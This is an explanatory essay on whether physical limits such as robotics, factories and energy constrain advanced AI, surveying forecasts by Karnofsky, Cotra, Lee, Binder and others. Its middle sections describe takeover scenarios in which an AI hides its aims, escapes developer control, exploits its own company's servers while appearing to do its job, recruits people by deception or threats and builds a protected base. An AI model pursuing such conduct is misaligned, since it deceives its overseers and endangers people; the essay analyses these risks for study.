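# How physical limits restrict what AI systems can do, and how the risk changes if those limits fall

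## What an AI system needs in order to change the physical world

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes in information and produces information, such as an essay, a computer program, a purchase order or a signal to a motor. This output changes the physical world only when a person or a machine acts on it. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much this dependence protects people. If a future AI system pursued goals its makers never intended, or a criminal used one to develop a weapon, the need for labor, factories, electricity and raw materials might prevent the harm, delay it for decades or delay it for a few weeks.

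In this debate, "physical limits" mostly means practical obstacles, such as the years it takes to build a factory or a robot's unreliable grip, rather than laws of nature such as the speed of light. Practical obstacles can change, so much of the disagreement is about when they will.

### From a decision to a machine

An AI system that runs a company's battery research might conclude that the work needs a new testing machine that nobody sells. It may design the machine in minutes, but building it requires five things: knowledge of the physical world, actuators, manufacturing, energy and materials.

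At the design stage, the system has to know how hot the battery cells will run, how much force a clamp can bear and how quickly the seals will age. Much of this is in textbooks and suppliers' data sheets. Where it isn't, somebody has to make a trial part and measure it.

The design then needs actuators. An actuator is anything that turns a decision into a physical effect, such as a motor, a robot arm, a valve, or a person following instructions. The AI system in the example has no body, but it can email a machine shop, and the machinist who clamps the steel and starts the mill is then its actuator. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a similar "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what advanced AI might achieve. It has no physical form, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, order materials and direct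 people. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note on what happens once automated factories build more automated factories, predicts that many early robots will be humanoid, because most equipment today suits human workers, and that later ones will take whatever shape does the job best.

Manufacturing here means the existing network of factories and suppliers. A machinist can make a bracket, but bearings, sensors and circuit boards come from factories, which get their own equipment from other factories. A workshop can often build one testing machine from catalogue parts, but building ten thousand takes production lines. Every factory uses energy, and every part is made from materials that someone mined and refined, such as iron ore, copper and the minerals in electric motor magnets.

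The five needs overlap, since a factory is a collection of actuators that consumes energy and materials. It is still useful to treat them separately, because having plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. For example, a country with plenty of power and steel may have nobody who can build a precision lathe.

Making computer chips requires a long chain of physical work. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains that to produce more chips by themselves, AI and robots would have to mine the raw materials, transport them, and build and operate the factories. The paper estimates that training a new leading AI model takes about three months, while fitting new chip technology into existing factories and then producing a useful stock of chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. By these estimates, delays grow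 as the work moves from software to construction and machinery, although the paper adds that AI-driven progress might shorten all of them.

### Two meanings of "lack of data"

Knowledge is the need that causes the most confusion, because people who say that AI lacks data about the physical world may mean either of two things. They may mean that there are too few recordings from which a robot could learn a skill, or that AI lacks facts that only measurement can supply.

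Engineers now train many robots on recorded examples. A useful example pairs what the robot's cameras saw with the commands its motors received at that moment, so a film of somebody folding a towel is missing the motor commands. Engineers usually collect both through teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers the robot through the task remotely. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Ken Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need roughly 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train large AI models, while the largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of data. Part of the reason for the gap is that people had already written books and web pages for their own purposes before anyone trained a language model on them, whereas robot data does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator (*Teach and Grow*,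 2026).

That stock of data is growing quickly. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, mentions a Chinese company founded in February 2026 that has more than a million hours (well over a century) of real-world data. The company collects it by paying people to do housework with its grippers. This count is not strictly comparable with Goldberg's, because people, rather than robots, moved the grippers.

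A lack of data can also limit what an AI system can do. Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but accelerators have not produced enough data to choose between them. He doubts that a superintelligent physicist would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The problem is milder in biology. Experiments on cells may take days or weeks because cells grow at their own speed, and researchers often cannot plan the next experiment until the last one has finished.

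The remedies also differ. A company short of recordings can hire ten thousand people at once to make more, or find a learning method that needs fewer examples. General AI models seem to help with this. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that Astra, an OpenAI language model that was not designed for physical work, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm. But better learning cannot reveal a quantity that nobody has measured and that existing results do not imply. Someone has to measure it with the right instrument, and sometimes that involves a wait that money cannot shorten.

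Robot recordings are scarce partly because facts about physical contact are scarce. Engineers would like to generate the recordings cheaply in simulation, and Goldberg reports that this works well for robots that fly or walk. It works badly for robots that handle objects, because whether a grip holds depends on slight deformations and on friction between microscopically uneven surfaces, which are extremely hard to measure or model. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass of water.

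### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits how fast a project can go, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots. AI may make thinking abundant, which raises the question of how much faster a project would go if the thinking sped up enormously but the physical work did not.

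Amdahl (1967) addressed a similar question in computing when he disputed the large gains that others expected from connecting many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in real production runs managed data. This work seemed to have to happen in sequence, so extra processors could not share it. He thought special-purpose design might halve the work but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third. Even with such reductions, it would limit the machine to between five and seven times its sequential speed, however many processors handled the rest.

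His paper contained no equations. The formula that now bears his name is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being accelerated, and s is the factor by which that part gets faster. The term (1 − p) is the share spent on everything else, and p/s is the time the accelerated part still takes, as a share of the original total. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the overall speed-up approaches its upper limit of 1/(1 − p).

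Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 of thinking and 40 of physical work. If AI speeds up only the thinking, the accelerated share, p, is 0.6. Even if the thinking took no time, the physical work would still take 40 days, so the project would run at most 2.5 times as fast.

| Days of thinking | Days of physical work | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 100 | 1 |
| 6 | 40 | 46 | 2.2 |
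| 0 | 40 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 20 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

Making the thinking ten times faster brings most of the gain that instant thinking would. The last two rows show the effect of halving the physical work. If people still do the thinking at the old speed, the whole project runs only 1.25 times as fast. Once the thinking is instant, the same halving doubles the project's speed, from 2.5 to 5 times the original. Speeding up the thinking therefore makes robots, automated laboratories and faster factories more valuable, and gives their owners a stronger reason to build them.

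The total speed-up also depends heavily on how much AI can accelerate physical work. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence for one field and estimated a speed-up of around 2 times from the AI of the day. For future systems, they gave upper figures of 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones. At those upper figures, the 100-day project would take 2.2 days, a speed-up of about 45 times. If cognitive work became 100 times faster but physical work did not speed up at all, the overall speed-up would be less than 2.5 times. Nearly all of the difference between these two results comes from the figure for physical work. That figure is also the less certain of the two, because the eight senior biomedical researchers whom the study consulted were sceptical that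 AI could greatly accelerate the design and running of experiments.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed project, but an AI system might take on more projects instead. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper that applies the law to AI-assisted work, contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which assumes that extra capacity is used to tackle more problems in the same time. A hundred projects could run at once, each still taking 40 days, if there were enough laboratories and technicians. Amdahl's law also treats the 40 days as fixed, when better thinking may remove some of them, for instance by picking out the five trials worth running from a list of fifty. The speedup ceiling of 2.5 therefore holds only if the physical work stays the same. Amodei expects a similar pattern more broadly, with other inputs heavily limiting intelligence at first and intelligence finding ways around more and more of them over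 time, though never around physical law.

### Four thresholds

Whether physical limits protect people depends on what they are supposed to protect people from. Debates often run four outcomes together:

- Local harm is injury, death or damage that stays within one place or organisation, such as an explosion after an AI system opens the wrong valve in a chemical plant.
- A catastrophe is death or destruction on the scale of a country or more, for example a pandemic that somebody starts with an AI-designed pathogen. The AI system need not gain anything by it, or survive it.
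- Lasting control means that AI systems direct human affairs against people's will and keep doing so while people resist. Many writers call the event that brings it about a takeover.
- Survival without people means that AI systems could keep running and multiplying if every human died.

The last of these is the most demanding. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra calls AI systems that meet it "self-sufficient" and describes what they would need. To stay switched on, they would have to direct robots that maintain and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To multiply, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Later they would have to find substitutes for whatever ran short. They would have to meet all five needs at once, without people to do anything they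 could not.

Lasting control may take much less than self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could keep firm control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks, much as a government holds power without growing its own food. But she points out that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also cause their own collapse. This gives a system a reason not to kill everyone only if it aims to keep running and understands that it depends on people. It would not prevent an accident or stop a person from using AI to kill.

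The four outcomes also need not happen in order. A catastrophe could happen without leaving any AI system in control, and AI systems might gain control without a catastrophe happening first. A limit may therefore block one outcome and leave another possible. For example, a shortage of capable robots would prevent AI systems from surviving without people, but would do little to stop local harm through a valve that a computer already operates.

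### The position in late 2026

By late 2026 AI systems are strong at software, mathematics and breaking into computer systems. This work all happens inside a computer, where a failed attempt does little harm and a program can often check the result at once. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Steve Newman (2026) observes that virtually all of the visible progress in AI is of this kind, and that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that the public can try. He distrusts the demonstration videos offered instead, because a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

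Robots are still weak at general physical work, meaning unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar places. The ChinaTalk reporters saw real gains at the robotics conference but judged that general-purpose robots were still a long way off. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robot maker Figure claims success in 56% of household trials in homes new to its machines. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store* reports that when another maker, Agibot, put six humanoids to work in a Shanghai shop for 24 hours, the cleaning robot met a full rubbish bin, left its route and wandered out of the store.

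Forethought expects the automation of physical work to keep lagging behind that of cognitive work, especially AI research. Physical work is more varied, data on how people do it is more expensive to gather, and it involves real-world frictions that software doesn't have. Robots also take longer to copy than software. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system soon after training it, but it would need years to build its first few million humanoid robots, even with a perfected design.

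## Three views of how far physical limits hold AI back

Researchers take three main views of how much these practical obstacles protect people. Some think the obstacles protect people very little, because a sufficiently capable AI system could make up for its lack of a body by using people, existing machines or new technology. Others think physical limits are real today but would disappear within years once AI can do human cognitive work. A third group expects hardware, repair, unwritten know-how and slow adoption to keep AI dependent on people for decades.

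### Limits protect little

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known early version of this view in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI system far more intelligent than any person that hides its aims while it gathers what it needs, and acts openly only once people can no longer stop it. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, lists the abilities Bostrom had in mind. The system can improve its own design, hack into software across the world, manipulate people, make a fortune, out-plan anyone who might catch it, and develop powerful weapons that are quick and cheap to build. Only the weapons require a laboratory or factory, and by then the system would have the money and helpers to get one.

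Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, put less weight on any particular plan. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its developer's control, gets money and human helpers over the internet and eventually releases an engineered disease. They claim that a much more capable mind would find some route, quite possibly one that nobody had listed, but they don't predict that events would go as they do in the story. A beginner can be sure of losing to a top chess program without knowing which moves will beat him. They likewise think it is a mistake to feel safe because every route one can think of looks blocked.

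But chess players start with equal forces. A grandmaster with only a king and two pawns will usually lose to an amateur with a full set of pieces, and an AI system with no robots or factories of its own starts with a similar handicap. The argument is incomplete without a reason to think this handicap is small.

Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence. He assumes that around 2036 a company builds an AI system that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. On his figures, training it takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The same computers could then run copies for a total of 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, which is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces and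 about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and multiply. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about such a population, even though none of its members could touch anything on Earth.

These copies would still have one serious physical weakness. They would run on servers in a limited number of places, and people could attack those places or switch them off. The Cold Takes scenario therefore turns on what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where AI systems can run servers and factories without interference. He suggests several ways to get one:

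- The AI systems could recruit people through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. These people would rent the land and servers in their own names, so the authorities would see only human property.
- They could exploit security holes in the company that runs them, and use its servers for their own purposes while appearing to do their jobs.
- If they already operated large numbers of military drones, they could defend some territory, or strike a deal with a government that would.

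From there the AI systems would make money, build factories, develop weapons and arrange for other manufacturers to sell robots with hidden back doors. Karnofsky thinks restricting AI to a small share of the world's computers would not remove the danger. He describes a world full of unused computing power as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman. A single AI system that escaped could copy itself onto rented machines, and to outsiders this might look like a few people running a trading firm.

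Karnofsky doesn't number his premises, but his argument needs four:

1. AI systems become at least as good as skilled people at remote work, and companies can run them in enormous numbers.
2. Some people will act for them, whether for money, from conviction, under threat or without knowing whom they serve.
3. With these people and the machines already connected to computers, the AI systems can build a protected base, and then enough force to win, before anyone stops them.
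4. The AI systems share an aim opposed to people's and cooperate on it.

Karnofsky assumes the cooperation for the sake of argument. It could easily be false, and the contest would look very different if some AI systems helped people defend themselves, but that depends on what AI systems will want. Among the premises about what they can physically do, the weakest is the build-up of force in premise 3, because it would be hard to hide. Servers, factories and weapons laboratories draw electricity, take deliveries and employ staff, and any human helper might talk. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He points to civil wars, in which people go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. He calls the headquarters scenario necessarily speculative and doesn't estimate how many helpers, how much power or how many months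 it would take. The scenario therefore makes a takeover by AI systems without bodies believable but gives little help in judging how likely one is.

A catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, would need neither an army nor a headquarters that could survive a siege.

### Limits fall fast

People who expect the limits to fall fast usually start from economics. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) observes that companies can always make more machines but can't manufacture workers. A second car plant is of little use if nobody is free to staff it, so rich economies consume most of what they produce and spend much of their investment on replacing worn-out equipment.

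Binder uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. If AGI could also run machines, it would remove this restriction. Factories could then build the robots that staff them, and those robots could build power plants, more factories and more robots. He calculates that physical output would double roughly every year. His calculation assumes no new technology and, unlike Bostrom's scenario, no AI smarter than people.

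The argument depends on the claim that an AI system able to do remote jobs could also do physical work. Binder's reason is that remote jobs already demand a good deal of physical understanding. A mechanical engineer reasons about shapes and forces, and an animator has to predict how bodies move. He argues that an AI system that could do every remote job would have the real-time control, spatial reasoning and ability to learn on the job that a robot needs.

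Binder is equally confident about robot bodies. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. When a person controls the machine, even simple hardware can do a lot. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Binder also expects that many robots won't need hands, since a factory designed for machines can attach the tool directly to the arm.

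Such robots would have to be cheap, and he thinks they would be, because a humanoid uses roughly the same kinds of parts as a car. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing one $30-an-hour worker at a time, would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. With a single eight-hour shift a day, it would take about four months.

In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that production could speed up before good robots exist. In their first stage, AI systems direct human workers, for example by following the work through phone cameras and microphones and giving advice as it happens. The productivity of workers and firms would move closer to that of today's best, and people who had lost office jobs would move into manual ones. Davidson and Hadshar guess that output might rise about tenfold before it was limited by what human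 bodies can do. Demand for more labour would then encourage investment in robots that replace people, until networks of factories could build more factories. In the last stage, very small machines would do the building. Davidson and Hadshar present this as a rough research note whose methods they don't fully trust, and they accept that people may choose to stop the process at any stage.

Stopping it might be hard. Binder argues that if one American state or one country banned the robots, the factories would go up elsewhere and the places that allowed them would grow rich. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra makes a similar argument about the AI industry, where she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption by more than a couple of years once AI systems had the necessary abilities. AI companies already automate as much of their own research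 as they can. If a supplier of chips or power moved too slowly, the AI companies could try to take over that work. Earlier AI systems would also have automated much of the supply chain by then, so the newest ones could use the arrangements already in place.

Put in order, the case runs:

1. AI will come to do the cognitive work that people do, at a competitive cost.
2. An AI system that can do this can also control machines well enough for industrial work.
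3. Industry already knows how to make machines that are good enough for that work, and can make them cheaply in large numbers.
4. Whatever still resists, such as stubborn tasks, regulation, scarce materials or slow adoption, costs years rather than decades.

Premise 3, about the machines, is the weakest. Operators turned to remote manipulators where a person could not be present, and where even a slow, expensive machine is worth having. A person with a split hook also has a good shoulder, a sense of balance and, often, another hand. These examples show that a crude gripper can do skilled work when something intelligent controls it, but not that a robot could do it at a worker's pace for years without constant repairs. The six-week payback calculation leaves out repairs.

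Binder has a reasonable defence of premise 4. He points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could all move to it, so production could grow about twentyfold before it ran short of people. He thinks engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

### Limits last

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, and in his experience physical technology always takes longer than people expect. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra about how soon AI could manage alone, his first example was Starship's wheeled delivery robots. Six years earlier he had visited George Mason University, where they delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere.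 Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, because he doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough. He suspects a mixture of unreliable machines, repair costs, the labour of looking after the robots, and thin profits.

Self-driving cars followed a similar course. About ten years ago, software from Waymo, a driverless taxi company, handled 99% of cases correctly. People thought they could predict when it would reach 99.99%, but this proved very hard. The software now works, but Lee expects Waymo to need years more to build enough cars and win approval in enough places to replace most taxi drivers.

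Lee thinks humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. Binder's $30,000 robot would have saved only about $5,000 in wages by then, so whether it ever paid for itself would depend on the repair bill. Lee therefore expects people and robots to keep working side by side. A company will often find it cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor, let it do 95% or 99% of the job, and pay a person to carry the parts over and fix the machine when it breaks.

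Rodney Brooks, who has been building humanoid robots since the early 1990s, is blunter. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticizes companies that promise a humanoid able to do any manual job, and he calls the belief that this will happen within decades "pure fantasy thinking". His main reasons are that no one has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, and that companies are training robots on video, which doesn't record touch. He also considers full-size walking robots dangerous to stand near, because they can fall with great force.

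But Brooks expects plenty of robots within fifteen years. He thinks they will have wheels, simple grippers or suction cups, and bodies suited to particular jobs, and that companies will go on calling them humanoids. His own company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has long experience and a commercial interest in the question. Binder's argument doesn't depend on humanoids, so Brooks's prediction weakens it less than it first appears to. If specialised machines could do most industrial work, industry might expand quickly without robots that match human dexterity.

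Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reach a similar conclusion by looking at how technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools. A company first has to turn an AI model into a product, then customers have to find a use for it and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. In slides of the same title, based on the same work, Narayanan separates these steps and expects the whole process to take decades. The guide to the thesis in the newsletter of the same name extends the claim to hypothetical AI systems that improve themselves, because faster progress in the laboratory would not remove the need for deployment, and many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system.

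In that guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of these limits are external *and should be*, so their position is partly a recommendation. They think people can and should keep AI under control, so the limits last partly because institutions maintain them. For example, a power company that lets an AI system plan its repairs but keeps human crews is deliberately preserving a physical limit.

A different kind of delay comes from tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing. AI systems would face the same problem unless they had already learned these things.

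Taken together, the case that limits last has these premises:

1. Robots that match the human body's combination of dexterity, endurance, low cost and easy repair are far off.
2. Machines that do most of a job leave a remainder for people, and that remainder shrinks slowly and unpredictably.
3. Even with a working machine, people need years to build factories, win approvals, reorganise workplaces and pass on tacit knowledge.
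4. Very capable AI will not shorten these steps much.

Premise 4 is the weakest. Human engineers developed Starship's robots and Waymo's cars, and human managers decided how to use them. If millions of AI systems could design a better elbow motor, plan the factory and learn the settings of each machine, the pace of those projects might be a poor guide to future progress. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may come gradually at first but denies that this makes it an ordinary technology. Lee himself accepts that enough smart AI systems would probably find some substitute for the human body, though he thinks this might take decades and a different kind of technology.

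Narayanan and Kapoor do not argue that slow adoption will delay attackers. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal could use an AI system against a hospital today, even though the hospital might take ten years to reorganise its work around the same system. They still see physical obstacles to a biological attack, since the attacker has to get materials, use specialised equipment and apply tacit knowledge. They want governments to strengthen those obstacles, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

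### The Cotra-Lee forecasts

Cotra and Lee disagree most sharply about self-sufficient AI, the point at which AI systems could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Taken literally, his numbers imply at least a 40% chance that it happens between 20 and 50 years from now, and a 30 to 40% chance that it happens later. So he sees self-sufficient AI as a real prospect within the lifetimes of people alive today, but a much more distant one than Cotra does.

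Cotra and Lee agree more about AI's ability to think. According to Cotra, Lee had written that he would not be surprised if AI systems had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within 10 years. But he doubts that they would have enough robot bodies to use. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because they have bad "brains". If better AI could make the existing bodies useful, the growth in robot production has already begun, and she thinks people could project it forward as they do with solar panels and batteries.

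Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose factories make 10,000 useful humanoids in the first year, roughly the production figure Cotra uses, and double their output every year after that.

| Robots built in total | Time needed |
|---|---|
| About 10 million | 10 years |
| 100 million | 14 years |
| 1 billion | 17 years |

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first fully working prototype to 100 million to a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. Annual doubling would produce about that many. Lee and Cotra may therefore disagree less about how fast the build-up goes than about when it starts. Lee thinks no robot yet exists that should count as the starting point. Cotra thinks "millions" of bodies could sustain an AI population of reasonable size, so if today's robots do count, annual doubling would supply enough of them within her 10-year timeframe.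 But robots that break down every week would add little to the number of working robots, even if factories made many of them.

They also disagree about how many people AI systems would need along the way. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. She asked Lee to imagine millions of highly automated machines, with only a thousand or so unskilled people doing the tasks the machines couldn't, each wearing a camera and an earpiece so an AI system could tell them what to do. Lee thinks it would take far more people, because the leftover tasks are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, somebody has to be at that mine. Someone else has to climb a telephone pole, and another person has to crawl under a floor to connect a cable.

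Lee's point is a good answer to Binder's point about moving workers to the tasks that remain. Binder's twentyfold growth assumes that people can get to those tasks and know how to do them. A laid-off accountant in Ohio can't immediately fill a job at a Chilean mine. But AI instruction through an earpiece would partly make up for missing skills, and people do move for work, so the problem Lee raises would slow the expansion but might not stop it.

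Lee accepts that AI systems could in theory run a whole society by giving people instructions through earpieces, at least a decade before robots could replace those people. He hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra thinks the risk depends most on how many people the AI system needs. A system that needs ten million workers to cooperate has to keep a large part of society on its side or under its control, while one that needs only a few hundred could manage with a mix of willing people and people it threatens.

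Each of them named evidence that would change their mind. Cotra would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next two or three years. Lee would conclude that he was wrong if the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots rose rapidly, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

### Where the views part

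A person can accept parts of all three views. Someone might agree with Lee that a fully automated economy is 50 years away and with Karnofsky that AI systems could take control long before that by working through people. Cotra forecasts that AI systems will become self-sufficient quickly, but also believes they might take over without being self-sufficient. Binder mentions both 2030 and 2050 but doesn't say when AGI will arrive, so someone who expects it late could share his view of what follows and still expect decades of human work. The disagreement comes down to five questions.

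1. How much can AI systems do through people and existing machines? Karnofsky thinks they could do enough to defeat humanity, provided they cooperate. Lee doubts that people would go along with it for long. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, think that one attacker could do harm much sooner.

2. What do robots lack? Cotra and Binder think the main shortage is intelligence, which AI companies are already working to supply. Brooks and Lee see serious problems with hands, durability and repair as well. Better software alone would bring capable robots quickly if Cotra and Binder are right, but would leave much of the work undone if Brooks and Lee are.

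3. How fast could automated industry copy itself? Binder's answer is that it could double about every year. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the case for doublings that eventually take only a week. Lee expects the last 1% of tasks to keep people in the process for a long time.

4. Would a shortage of energy, minerals or chips set the pace? Binder thinks that only oil would truly run short, and that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double than one. Davidson and Hadshar also guess that resources would not hold growth back, but they want more research on it. Lee's doubts are mostly about the people and machines needed to get materials out of the ground and turn them into chips.

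5. Does new technology have to wait for physical experiments? Cotra can imagine superintelligent AI directing laboratory work until it has tiny machines that copy themselves, which would make the state of today's robots much less important. She doesn't think anyone can confidently call this very unlikely. Lee expects such discoveries to come more slowly. Bostrom's scenario also depends on the answer, because his AI system has to develop its decisive weapons before anybody notices what it is doing.

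## Whether AI systems can act through people and machines already in place

Karnofsky's takeover scenario depends on human helpers and on machines that AI systems can reach over a network. An AI system could pay people to help, persuade them, or deceive them about what the work is for. Some evidence now exists on each of these, most of it from 2026.

### Paying people

On 1 February 2026, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Becher (2026) explains how the hiring works in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. A developer connects an agent to the site, and the agent searches for people by location, skill and hourly rate. It can message one of them or advertise the job. The site holds the payment until the worker uploads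 proof of the work, usually a photograph, and the agent accepts it.

By 18 February the site had more than 11,000 job advertisements, according to Semafor. The jobs included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. This example shows, on a small scale, that an AI system can solve a physical problem by hiring a person.

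Workers signed up much faster than jobs appeared. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* counted more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents in the first days. Becher reports that by March over 590,000 people were competing for about 11,300 jobs. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites the site's claim of 776,000 sign-ups, and RentAHuman's homepage has since shown a count of more than 787,000 profiles. Signing up is free, so many of these people may never have intended to do much.

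Reece Rogers of WIRED spent two days looking for work on RentAHuman and earned nothing, as he recounts in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent contacted him, even though he asked for only $5 an hour. When he applied for jobs himself, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He also found that company founders were closely directing agents that were supposed to be acting alone.

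Even the figure of 11,000 advertisements is probably misleading. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every active public listing on 20 February and got 303. Those listings offered 12,049 places for workers, exactly the total number of jobs shown on the homepage. The site was probably counting places rather than listings, since a single listing might be for 500 people to follow a social media account.

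Of the 303 listings, 99 had arrived through channels meant for software. A person can use those channels too, but the timing suggests automation, because the busiest account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. The true share of automated listings could be higher, since a program can also operate the ordinary website. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, later audited 779 tasks that were public on 31 May and found that 72, from only 20 displayed names, carried a label naming an agent or bot as the employer. These labels are unreliable, since all 99 listings from the software channels in the February sample were labelled "human". Neither study can establish how many jobs an AI system thought of by itself, and JURIST observes that the agents usually work for a company or developer.

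It is also unclear how much work anyone finished. Tani has said that workers completed more than 5,500 jobs by March, but this is the company's own count. Mehta and Deshkumar found 37 listings marked as completed, 35 of which showed no worker hired. They give the share of places filled as 0.8%, although another count in their paper implies about 2.4%. By the time of YeckehZaare's audit, employers had cancelled more than half of the tasks.

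The site had plenty of applicants, so its low completion rate doesn't mean that an AI system would struggle to hire people. In February the median listing drew 29 applications and paid $25 per worker, so a thousand errands at that price would cost about $25,000. The site lacked employers with useful work to offer and a reliable way to get that work done.

Much of the early work wasn't physical either. Only 14 of the 303 February listings required someone to be at a particular place. In May, nearly half of the tasks involved physical action. Of the 72 tasks with an agent or bot label, three-quarters did, partly because 30 were research fieldwork. The company says it has moved on to larger trials. *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, mentions a laundromat managed by AI and workers who record household chores for training robots, but gives no figures for how well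 these went.

### Persuading and deceiving people

Someone who believes in an AI system's cause might work for nothing and take risks for it, while a worker motivated by money may leave for a better offer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on British policy. They then exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, without knowing which, and rated the position again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group, who chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

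AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. After 43 of the debaters had two four-hour sessions of practice with the AI that had beaten them, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

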